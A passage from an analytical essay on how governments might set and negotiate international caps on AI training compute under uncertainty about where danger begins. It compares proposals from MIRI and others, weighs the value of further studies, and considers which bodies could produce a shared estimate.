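| 1 | 10^26.4 | 10^25.7 |
| 2 | 10^24.7 | 10^23.3 |
| 3 | 10^23.1 | 10^21.0 |

Uncertainty would raise the cap only if officials tolerated a risk above 50%.

Strict risk tolerances quickly lead to caps too low for anyone to enforce. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of 2026 proposals from a forecasting group, mentions that the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. With a standard deviation of two, a total risk of one in a billion would mean a cap of 10^16 FLOP, which a single A100 chip performs in about half a minute. Even the 10^21 FLOP in the bottom row would take less than a day on the 16 chips that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

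A reader of MIRI's post on thresholds thinks superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, and argues that governments should choose a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing a limit that low. Any cap set at a quantile of the distribution can face the same problem. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, there is a 2.3% chance that danger begins below 10^22 FLOP. If governments can't police runs below that level, no enforceable cap can bring the risk down to 1%.

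### Weighing each further order of magnitude

The quantile rule ignores what a higher cap is worth. Under the marginal rule, officials raise the cap until the benefit of one more order of magnitude, B, equals the added probability of harm times its cost, L. If f(x) is the probability per order of magnitude at the exponent x, they stop where:

f(x) × L = B

Environmental economists face the same problem with lakes and fisheries that may collapse at an unknown point. A commenter on Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) describes the solution as weighing a small change in the probability of a large loss. In an example from Pannell Discussions, a manager who knows exactly where the threshold lies is certain to cross it by going from 0.49 to 0.51, but the same step adds only 4% to the risk for a manager who is unsure of its location.

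The next table applies the marginal rule to the invented median of 10^28 FLOP.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Cap if the loss is 100 times the benefit of one order (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Cap if the loss is 10 times the benefit (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25.3 | 10^26.3 |
| 2 | 10^23.1 | 10^25.6 |
| 3 | 10^21.2 | 10^25.7 |
| 4 | 10^19.4 | No stopping point |

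More uncertainty keeps lowering the cap when the loss is 100 times the benefit, but when the loss is 10 times the benefit, the cap falls at first and then rises. In the second case, the rule sets no cap at a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, because no single order of magnitude of compute adds as much as 10 percentage points to the risk.

A wider curve moves probability from the middle into the tails. At 10^24 FLOP, widening the standard deviation from one order of magnitude to three raises the added risk per order of magnitude from 0.01% to 5.5%. At the median, the same change cuts it from 40% to 13%. Widening a bell curve raises the added risk at levels more than one standard deviation below the median and lowers it at levels closer to the median.

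Uncertainty is therefore a reason for a lower cap when the harm is severe enough to keep the cap far below the median. If the loss is a million times the benefit of an order of magnitude more compute, as it might be for human extinction, the cap falls to about 10^18 FLOP at a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Governments would then set it as low as they could enforce. For a milder harm such as automated fraud, the cap belongs near the median, and uncertainty about where the danger begins can be a reason to allow more compute.

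L should also reflect the chance that a dangerous model leads to a catastrophe. If only one in ten would, a loss of 100 times the benefit counts as 10 times, which raises the cap by 2.5 orders of magnitude when the standard deviation is two. Above the median, each further order of magnitude adds less risk than the one before, so the formula can imply that the cap should rise indefinitely. This is a flaw, because raising the cap indefinitely would make sense only if people could still enjoy the benefits after the catastrophe.

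Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found that precaution similarly rises and then falls as uncertainty grows in a model of pollution. A manager who is certain of being just below the threshold gains nothing by polluting less. With some uncertainty, cutting pollution is worthwhile because it lowers the chance of crossing. When uncertainty is very large, the cuts cost more than the tiny reduction in risk is worth. Crossing their threshold is reversible, but releasing a dangerous AI model may not be. They cite many studies of irreversible collapse in which uncertainty reduces precaution, but also work by Tsur and Zemel in which uncertainty about a threshold's location always increases precaution.

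Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, suggest that this explains a common dispute over whether regulators should make costly cuts before they know more. The two sides may have the same goals and model, and differ only in how uncertain they are. People who disagree about a cap on AI training could check whether this is true of them by comparing the standard deviations of their distributions.

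Officials who don't trust any distribution can plan for the worst case. The economist Xepapadeas derives minimum safety standards for ecosystems this way. For AI, the worst case is that danger begins at so little compute that a cap there couldn't be enforced, so this approach doesn't produce a usable number.

### What the proposed caps imply

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the limits in four proposed agreements. One is *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Another is Aguirre's proposal, set out in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. The last three columns of the table use an invented bell curve that assumes 2026 algorithms and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

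| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Risk left if the median is 10^28 | Median that would leave 5% (FLOP) | Median that would leave 1% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | 10^22 | 2.3% | 10^27.3 | 10^28.7 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 6.7% | 10^28.3 | 10^29.7 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 31% | 10^30.3 | 10^31.7 |
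| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 | 31% | 10^30.3 | 10^31.7 |

Supporters of a cap at 10^27 FLOP may have a higher danger bar in mind, so they are not necessarily willing to accept a 31% risk. *Close the Gates* (2023), an earlier version of Aguirre's essay, argues against training networks that are better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Such a network probably takes more compute to train than one that can only hack. If OpenAI is right that GPT-6 Astra has reached its Critical level in cyber, a limit of 10^27 FLOP makes sense only with this higher bar.

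The proposals with higher caps also rely on other controls. Under *Keep the Future Human*'s tiers, a developer needs a national authority to approve its safety plan before it trains a model that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, even below the cap. *A Narrow Path* also limits processing speed to 10^19 FLOP/s, at which 10^27 operations would take about three years. These controls make a dangerous model below the cap less likely to lead to harm, which justifies a higher cap under the marginal rule.

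The 10^25 figure may not be meant as a strict limit. The taxonomy lists it as one, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as an example of an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both, so he may have intended the stricter reading.

Existing laws use similar thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 classifies a model as "frontier" above 10^26. A reader who cited both figures in a comment on MIRI's post suspected that lawmakers chose them for political feasibility. Both laws impose duties on developers instead of prohibiting the training runs, so the thresholds are weak evidence of how much risk lawmakers would tolerate under a cap.

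### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI doesn't give a probability distribution or say how much risk it would tolerate. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it accepts that a cap set too low would forgo a huge amount of value. But it thinks nobody knows how much compute superintelligence or an automated AI researcher would require, and that the limit should therefore be conservative.

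MIRI also thinks current models may be close to dangerous. When it wrote its explanation, it had heard anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside AI companies, and it considered it plausible that AI could do frontier research by itself within a couple of years. It also worries that inspectors would find it much harder to verify a ban on dangerous research if many people had an automated researcher.

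The expected delay of one to two years before the agreement takes effect pushes the cap down further. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years will match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. If it falls tenfold a year, the equivalent is 10^26. At MIRI's highest estimate, a factor of 60, it is 3.6 × 10^27, more than the largest runs of 2026. The cap would then fail to keep new models below today's frontier, which is what it recommends as a precaution. (Someone worried about job losses might want to stay below the frontier for its own sake.)

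One argument for a higher cap is that it is easier to monitor, because inspectors are more likely to notice 100,000 chips than 1,000. MIRI acknowledged this but gave it little weight. The next table shows how easily inspectors could spot a data center, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long the data center would take to reach each cap if every chip performed 10^15 operations a second without interruption.

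| H100 equivalents | Visibility from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container, with no unusual cooling | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |

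A cheater with a container of chips could therefore exceed MIRI's cap within months, while small hidden sites would be unlikely to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP. The higher cap isn't safer, though, because a run of 10^24 FLOP would be legal under it. But because of such cheating, a low cap reduces risk by less than the distribution suggests, while it still restricts lawful developers in full.

MIRI tries to limit what people would lose under its cap. People could keep using models that predate the agreement, including those trained with more compute than the cap allows, and governments could exempt uses such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medicine. MIRI means its lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP to be high enough that hobbyists don't cross it by accident.

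A cap of 10^24 FLOP is less conservative than it first appears, because better algorithms lower the onset. On the invented curve with a standard deviation of two, the risk under this cap is 2.3% with 2026 algorithms. After two years, the risk is 6% if the onset falls threefold a year and 16% if the onset falls tenfold a year.

### The objection from larger runs

The largest training runs so far have used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times MIRI's proposed limit, and no catastrophe has followed. Critics conclude that smaller runs must be safe too, so the limit could be much higher. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by ten to allow for better algorithms would give a limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

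*A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) offers some support for this reasoning. In its model, a manager uses up a natural resource that collapses if it falls below an unknown level. As long as reserves stay above their lowest point so far, the manager runs no risk and learns nothing new about that level. By analogy, repeating a training run of a size that developers have already tried adds no risk.

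The analogy requires a fixed threshold, but danger-onset compute falls as methods improve. The table shows how long it takes for a run at each cap to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2026 algorithms.

| Cap | Onset falls 3-fold a year | Onset falls 10-fold a year | Onset falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
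| 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |

At a tenfold rate of progress, the critics' allowance would run out after a year, possibly before the agreement took effect. MIRI's cap would last only about a year beyond the expected delay, unless restrictions on research slowed progress. Existing models may also have undiscovered dangers.

The critics have a good case against 10^24 FLOP as a limit for the methods of 2026, but a cap has to hold for years. If governments could agree to lower a cap quickly, they could reasonably start with a higher one.

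### Pacing without a fixed limit

The AI Futures Project proposed its four options after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. It designed them for the United States alone, and none sets a limit in FLOP. The simplest is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.

A milder version reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. If a company would otherwise have spent half its compute on capabilities (an invented share), its largest training run shrinks by one order of magnitude. But the permitted run grows with the company's total compute, so if that total grows fourfold a year, the largest run returns to its old size after 20 months.

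Another option would let companies use AI models in their own AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year, a nine-month-old model has about 0.8 orders of magnitude less effective compute than the newest. The rule would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but it wouldn't directly limit training runs.

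The AI Futures Project considers a ceiling on risk, as estimated by outside assessors, the ideal option if governments can carry it out well. Its example is an average of 1% existential risk per company per month, which adds up to 42% over 18 months with three companies. On the invented curve with a standard deviation of two, tolerating a 40% risk would put the cap at about 10^27.5 FLOP, higher than any in the table of proposals. The comparison is rough, because an AI takeover is much worse than a model crossing a danger bar.

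The group admits that its ceiling is in one sense enormously high. It based the figure on what the United States might achieve alone while other countries keep developing AI. An international agreement would restrain those countries too, so the countries that joined could reasonably insist on a much lower risk.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree on whether to start now.

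The longer a limit lasts, the more computing power may build up that is not used for training. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with a temporary worldwide pause on new training runs. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that software progress would pause from about 2030 while total computing power grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

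If the deal collapsed, developers could attempt training runs 10,000 times larger than before. The invented curve puts 62% of the probability between 10^27 and 10^31 FLOP, and a developer could cross that whole range in one jump, without intermediate models that might have shown signs of danger. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement would restrict the supply of computing power instead and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. Governments that want a low cap to last for many years probably need to limit the number of chips as well.

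## What better measurement would be worth

A study is worth paying for if its result could lead governments to a better cap. The value of information is the expected loss from setting the cap now minus the expected loss from setting it after the evidence arrives. To calculate this value, an analyst needs the probability of each possible result and the cap that governments would choose after seeing that result.

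In an invented example, danger begins at a low level of compute with probability 0.2 and at a high level with probability 0.8. A low cap loses benefits worth 10 in either case. A high cap leads to a loss of 100 if danger begins at the low level and no loss otherwise. Officials who decide now expect to lose 10 with the low cap and 0.2 × 100 = 20 with the high one, so they choose the low cap. If they knew where danger begins, they would need the low cap only one time in five, and their expected loss would be 0.2 × 10 = 2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8.

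Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives an alarm 80% of the time when the onset is low and 10% of the time when it is high. The probability of an alarm is then 24%. An alarm raises the chance of a low onset to 67%, so officials choose the low cap. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 5%, and they choose the high cap. The expected cost is 0.24 × 10 for the low cap plus 0.04 × 100 for the low onsets that the test misses, or 6.4 in total. The expected cost without the test is 10, so the test is worth 3.6 minus the cost of running it.

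A test is also worth less if it takes time. If the low cap's cost of 10 is spread evenly over ten years, and officials keep that cap in place during a one-year study, the test is worth only 2.8. The low cap is still the better one to hold during the study. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats scaling up a technology as irreversible, so restraint now preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives later.

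### Evidence that cannot change the cap

The high cap is the better choice only if the chance of a low onset is below 10%. A weaker test might catch half of low onsets, with the same rate of false alarms. If it raises no alarm, the chance of a low onset falls from 20% to 12%, which is still above 10%. Officials would choose the low cap whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to them.

The value also depends on what officials believe beforehand. The next table again uses the better test, which catches 80% of low onsets.

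| Chance of a low onset before the test | Best cap now | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | High | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 6.3 |
| 20% | Low | 8 | 3.6 |
| 50% | Low | 5 | 0 |

The test is worth most to officials who can't decide between the two caps, and nothing to those who are fairly sure either way.

Higher stakes require a more accurate test. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, officials would accept the high cap only if the chance of a low onset were below 0.1%. The test can't lower their estimate from 20% to that level, so it becomes worthless, although perfect knowledge is still worth 8. If governments have already set the cap as low as inspectors can enforce, evidence of greater danger can't lower it further, so a test helps them only if its result might justify raising the cap.

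### Published estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has measured the value of information for questions about AI risk, but it measured changes in belief instead of better decisions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. If c is the event and U is extinction, the value of the question is:

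P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Dividing the result by its maximum gives the expected share of the uncertainty about U that the answer would resolve.

The best question, about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.34%. A question about compute restrictions, taken from a popular forecasting platform, scored 0.13%. These scores are rough because the forecasters spent a minute or less on some of their estimates.

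A question can score high on this measure without being useful for setting a cap. The weaker test in the example would resolve about 15% of the uncertainty about the onset, more than twice as much as the best question would, yet it would never change the decision. The answer to the best question would also come too late, since a "yes" means many people have already died.

Climate economists have calculated what information is worth to a decision. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* estimates the benefit of knowing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. If governments aim to limit warming to 2.0 °C, full knowledge from the start would be worth $5.87 trillion a year in 2005 dollars, or nearly 4% of world output. Learning gradually while cutting emissions would be worth $3.31 trillion. Full knowledge is worth about 4.5 times as much with this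 target as with a 2.5 °C target.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what better measurement of danger-onset compute would be worth. The closest work concerns a different unknown, the productivity of safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper (Gan, 2026), models a regulator who limits both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. If the regulator has to allow for productivity as low as 69% of the central estimate, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under one workable plan. If the regulator can rule out anything below the central estimate, the loss drops to 4.1%. But if productivity matches the central estimate, the second plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 2% for the first, so customers gain partly because the regulator accepts more risk. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's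 judgments, not measurements.

### Ranking the candidate studies

Under the quantile rule, a study moves the cap by shifting the median and by narrowing the distribution. If a study cuts the standard deviation of one input from s to r, the median typically shifts by √(s² − r²), in either direction. The table below applies this to an onset extrapolated from test scores, using invented standard deviations of 1.1 orders of magnitude for the danger bar, 0.8 for the slope, 0.6 for the compute of existing models and 0.4 for post-training. It assumes that disclosure removes the uncertainty about existing models' compute, and that each of the other three studies halves the standard deviation of one of the remaining inputs.

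| Study, best first | Uncertainty it reduces | Typical shift in the median (orders of magnitude) | Cost or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training compute | Compute of existing models | 0.6 | Almost nothing |
| Danger tests within one model family | Slope of scores against compute | 0.7 | About $15 million of compute |
| Uplift trials | Where real danger lies on a test | 1.0 | 153 novices in the 2025 trial |
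| Measurement of post-training gains | Gain after the main training run | 0.3 | At least 1% on top of training |
| Expert elicitation | Weights and the danger bar | Not calculated | 24 interviews, 8 forecasters |
| Human-judge experiment | Slowdown in the Direct Approach | Usually none | No published estimate |

Disclosing training compute is the first priority because developers already have the figures and would only need to report them confidentially to a regulator. If GPT-6 Astra turned out to have used 10^26 FLOP instead of nearly 10^27, and OpenAI's Critical rating is right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP could no longer prevent models with that level of hacking ability, even if algorithms did not improve after 2026.

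For the second study, a developer would train models of several sizes with the same methods and give them all the same danger tests. Seven runs, spaced half an order of magnitude apart from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, would use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. They would cost about $15 million at MIRI's price of around a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP. In the earlier invented example, slopes between 1 and 2 put the onset between 10^27.5 and 10^29 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. If scores scatter around the line by 0.3 logits, the seven runs would narrow this range to between 10^27.8 and 10^28.4. This assumes that the line stays straight at higher compute and that the smallest models score above zero. Developers have already carried out runs at least as large as any of these, so the study should be fairly safe.

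Uplift trials could shift the estimate most, but they need many people. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in the 2025 trial's internet-only group. It would also have to include models trained with different amounts of compute to show how much compute a model needs before it starts to help. If models become dangerous for cyberattacks at lower compute than for biology, reassuring results from a biology trial won't raise the cap.

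Researchers could measure post-training gains on the same model family by fine-tuning each model in several ways. If the gain were equivalent to 20 times the training compute instead of 5, the onset would be 0.6 orders of magnitude lower. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement as methods improve.

Elicitation can help funders choose which studies to support, though it produces no new observations of models. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that superforecasters learn most from questions about concrete harm, while experts prefer questions about advanced capabilities or alignment. If that is right, an uplift trial would persuade skeptics more than another curve of test scores would. McCaslin and colleagues found their process labor-intensive and suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

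The human-judge experiment comes last, although the uncertainty it addresses is very large. Barnett and Besiroglu say that experiments could reduce the uncertainty in their estimate by several orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's ranges support this. With the refitted scaling law, knowing the slowdown exactly would narrow the 80% interval from about 15 orders of magnitude to 11. The remaining 11 come from uncertainty about k, the length over which a model has to pass for human. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest learning more about k by applying the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and comparing its predictions with the compute that mastering those games actually took.

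The judge experiment would still give only an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI. Cooke et al. (2015) explain that information from climate satellites can help in two ways. Early proof of fast warming can trigger a stricter policy sooner, and early proof of slow warming can avoid needless expense. The judge experiment can help only in the first way. If people turned out to be 290 times slower than an ideal judge, the central estimate of the bound would fall to about 10^27 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, which could justify a lower cap. If people turned out to be faster than expected, the bound would rise, but this would not justify raising the cap, because models can become dangerous far below the bound.

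### When the experiment is the hazard

The most informative experiment would be to train a model with more compute than any before it and test it. The invented curve has a median of 10^28 FLOP, assuming 2026 algorithms, and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. On that curve, if all runs up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP are below the bar, a run ten times larger has a 25% chance of crossing it.

Gan uses the term "step hazard" for the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, so moving slowly reduces it only if safety research progresses in the meantime.

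The two-state example can include this hazard. Suppose a large run would reveal the onset with certainty but, if the onset is low, would cause the loss of 100 with probability h. Its net value is 8 − 20h, so it beats the safer test, which is worth 3.6, only if h is below 22%. With a loss of 10,000, the net value is 8 − 2,000h, and the run is worth doing only if h is below 0.4%. A larger loss increases the run's risk but not its benefit, because the low cap already protects officials from that loss. After the Hugging Face break-in, it would be hard to show that h is that small.

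Koh and Sanguanmoo compare learning by scaling up with learning by waiting, and argue for an adaptive speed limit, where the regulator caps how far developers can scale in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that, in their model, this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how developers learn or how strongly they favor taking risks. They do not say where the limits should be.

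They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. This is a fair argument for some learning by doing. But they made it in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, and good outcomes so far don't show that the next increase in scale is safe.

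Research on efficient training can lower the onset it is meant to measure. If a study detects 80% of low onsets but also produces methods that raise the chance of a low onset from 20% to 30%, its value in the example falls from 3.6 to 0.9. Publishing the methods would also help covert projects.

Researchers can avoid much of this by studying methods that are already public. For example, extending Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on algorithmic progress from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000 a run at MIRI's price. The results would help show how fast the onset will fall under a cap, without giving a covert project any new methods.

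## Agreeing on an estimate between governments

Rival governments would have to agree on an international cap. They could agree on the evidence, on a probability range for how much training compute makes AI dangerous, or on a rule that turns the range into a cap. A government can accept one of these and still reject the next.

Two governments can accept the same facts, such as how much compute a model used and how it scored on a danger test, and still draw different curves, because one trusts the trend in hacking scores and the other trusts biological anchors. They can also accept the same curve and want different caps. On the invented curve with a median of 10^28 FLOP (2026 algorithms) and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a government that tolerates a 5% risk wants a cap of 10^24.7 FLOP, and one that tolerates 1% wants 10^23.3.

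Two governments can disagree about both how much risk to accept and how much compute is dangerous, yet want the same cap. If the government that tolerates only a 1% risk thinks the median is 10^29.4 FLOP, it also wants a cap of about 10^24.7 FLOP, and both can sign the same treaty. But they have no shared way to decide what new evidence means, so the treaty may break down the first time they try to revise it.

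IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that concrete thresholds can help opposing sides compromise, because the dispute over slowing AI research comes partly from different predictions about what AI will be able to do. A government that doubts AI will ever reach a threshold gives up little by promising to act if it does.

### Why a government might shade its estimate

Once governments have agreed on a rule for setting the cap from the estimate, whoever changes the estimate also changes the cap. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that each side's incentives may depend heavily on the gap between the leading country and the next. He estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. IFP puts the lead at about eight months and estimates that the United States has ten times as much AI compute as China.

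A country with far more chips than its rival loses that advantage under a low cap, because the rival also has enough chips for every permitted run. The leading country therefore has a reason to claim that danger begins at a high level of compute, and its rival has a reason to claim that it begins at a low one. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. But their draft lets countries keep models that they trained before the agreement. A leader that cares most about those models might prefer a low cap, which makes it harder for others to catch up. Negotiators therefore can't tell which estimate a government will favor just from knowing who is ahead.

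A government can also mislead others by withholding evidence. If it has secretly found a more efficient way to train models, it knows that dangerous AI takes less compute than others think, but saying so would reveal the discovery and invite a lower cap. IFP describes a similar problem with managing risk, where each side may gain power by leaving its share of a common danger unmanaged, and so may falsely claim to be careful.

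Suppose two governments each submit a curve, and negotiators set the cap at the 5% quantile of an equally weighted linear pool. If both honestly report the invented curve, the cap is 10^24.7 FLOP. If one reports a median of 10^30, the cap rises only to 10^25.3. If it reports 10^26, the cap falls to 10^23.3. Exaggerating the danger moves the cap more than twice as far as exaggerating safety, because the 5% quantile depends mostly on the lower curve. The linear pool therefore offers some protection against a government that exaggerates safety to keep training, but less against one that exaggerates danger to hold back its rival.

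Governments could reduce the temptation to skew the estimate by agreeing on it before they decide how much risk to tolerate. They would then have to argue openly about how much risk to accept, instead of hiding that choice in the estimate. This works only once, because everyone will know the tolerated risk when the estimate is first revised. Later estimates have to come from people who don't answer to either government.

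### Bodies that could produce the estimate

| Body | Status in November 2026 | Main contribution | Power over a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Second edition published in February 2026 | Summary of the evidence | None |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 members appointed in February 2026 | Summary of the evidence | None |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten members, without China | Comparable test results | None |
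| US-China dialogue | Announced in September 2026 | Exchange of testing methods, incident alerts | None |
| Technical body in MIRI's draft | Proposal only | Tests of new models, revised thresholds | Yes, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, doesn't recommend policies. Where experts disagree, it usually sets out what some believe and why others doubt it, as the 2025 edition did. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite that edition for the view of some experts that AI could lead to the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", which others dispute. This wording is fair to both sides, but officials can't calculate a cap from it without knowing how probable each side thinks the outcome is.

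The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States voted against appointing them, so it might not accept a range from the panel.

The network of institutes includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and six others. Its members have tested models together since 2024, partly to learn how differences in method and language change the results. If two institutes get the same score from the same model, neither government can easily dismiss the score. IFP wants the network to cooperate with countries outside it that have similar institutes, such as China.

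The dialogue between the United States and China is the only existing channel in the table limited to the two countries MIRI would put in charge. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that Presidents Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. This could help them agree on evidence, but a cap is much further away. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve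 American leadership.

MIRI's technical body is the only one in the table that could change a cap. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that the body could test new models to update the thresholds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to create it. They suggest working up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency. In MIRI's version, the two countries would in effect agree on the evidence before negotiating any limits, by telling each other about their most consequential AI systems and giving notice of major training runs.

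### The precedent of climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have given governments a range of this kind since 1990 for climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 1979, a panel of American scientists put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave the same range in 1990. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, then returned to 1.5 °C in 2013. It did not narrow the range substantially until 2021, when it gave 2.5 to 4 °C.

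The 2021 authors combined several lines of evidence, including the physics of clouds and other processes, temperature records since the industrial revolution, and ancient climates. They called the range "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%, and a wider range of 2 to 5 °C "very likely", which means at least 90%. The 2013 authors published a range without a best estimate when the lines of evidence disagreed.

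The IPCC also separates science from politics. Scientists write the chapters. Governments then approve a short summary line by line, and the scientists check that it still agrees with the chapters. The governments negotiate targets elsewhere. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C, although the range for climate sensitivity was as wide as it had been in 1979. Governments can therefore agree on a goal despite a wide range of estimates, but keeping to the goal is harder. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their latest climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

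In IPCC language, the invented curve has a likely range of 10^26.1 to 10^29.9 FLOP and a very likely range of 10^24.7 to 10^31.3 FLOP, both assuming 2026 algorithms. The likely range would be a poor basis for a cap, because there is a 17% chance that danger begins below its lower end. Governments would have to ask for the 5% and 1% quantiles, the hardest part of the distribution to agree on.

The comparison also fails because climate sensitivity hardly changes over a few decades, whereas danger-onset compute falls while scientists are measuring it, and some of their research may lower it further. The IPCC mostly relies on published research and public temperature records, while much of the evidence about AI models is secret. Oil companies had reasons to dispute the IPCC's findings but didn't collect the temperature data, whereas AI companies train the models, run many of the danger tests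 and decide which results to publish.

In the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44 on a scale from −2 to 2). The next table shows who the experts wanted to set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
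| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents still wanted companies to contribute (1.12), though they rated input from academic and research institutions higher (1.43). They agreed that thresholds should be the same across countries (1.14), but were close to neutral on whether scaling laws should inform compute thresholds (0.31). About two thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada, so the survey is weak evidence of what China would accept.

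### Confidential data and dissent

Governments need a way to use secret evidence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's staff look at a developer's training data under supervision, a log records what they open, and inspectors can't take storage devices out of the building. One precedent is the START I treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union used a classified side agreement to share the locations of their strategic weapons.

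The technical body would also keep the details of its own model tests secret, unless its head decided that releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. It would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, but other countries would have to take much of the estimate on trust. The body could help them by publishing two ranges, one based only on public evidence and one that also includes the secret evidence. The gap between the two would show these countries how much the estimate depends on evidence they can't see, although a large gap might also hint at a secret discovery.

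Experts who disagree can publish separate distributions, but governments have to agree on one cap. The United States and China each have a veto in MIRI's draft, so either can undo an emergency reduction after 30 days or block an increase. This favors the less worried government, because better algorithms make a fixed cap weaker every year. A cap that fell automatically unless both governments voted to stop it would favor the more worried one.

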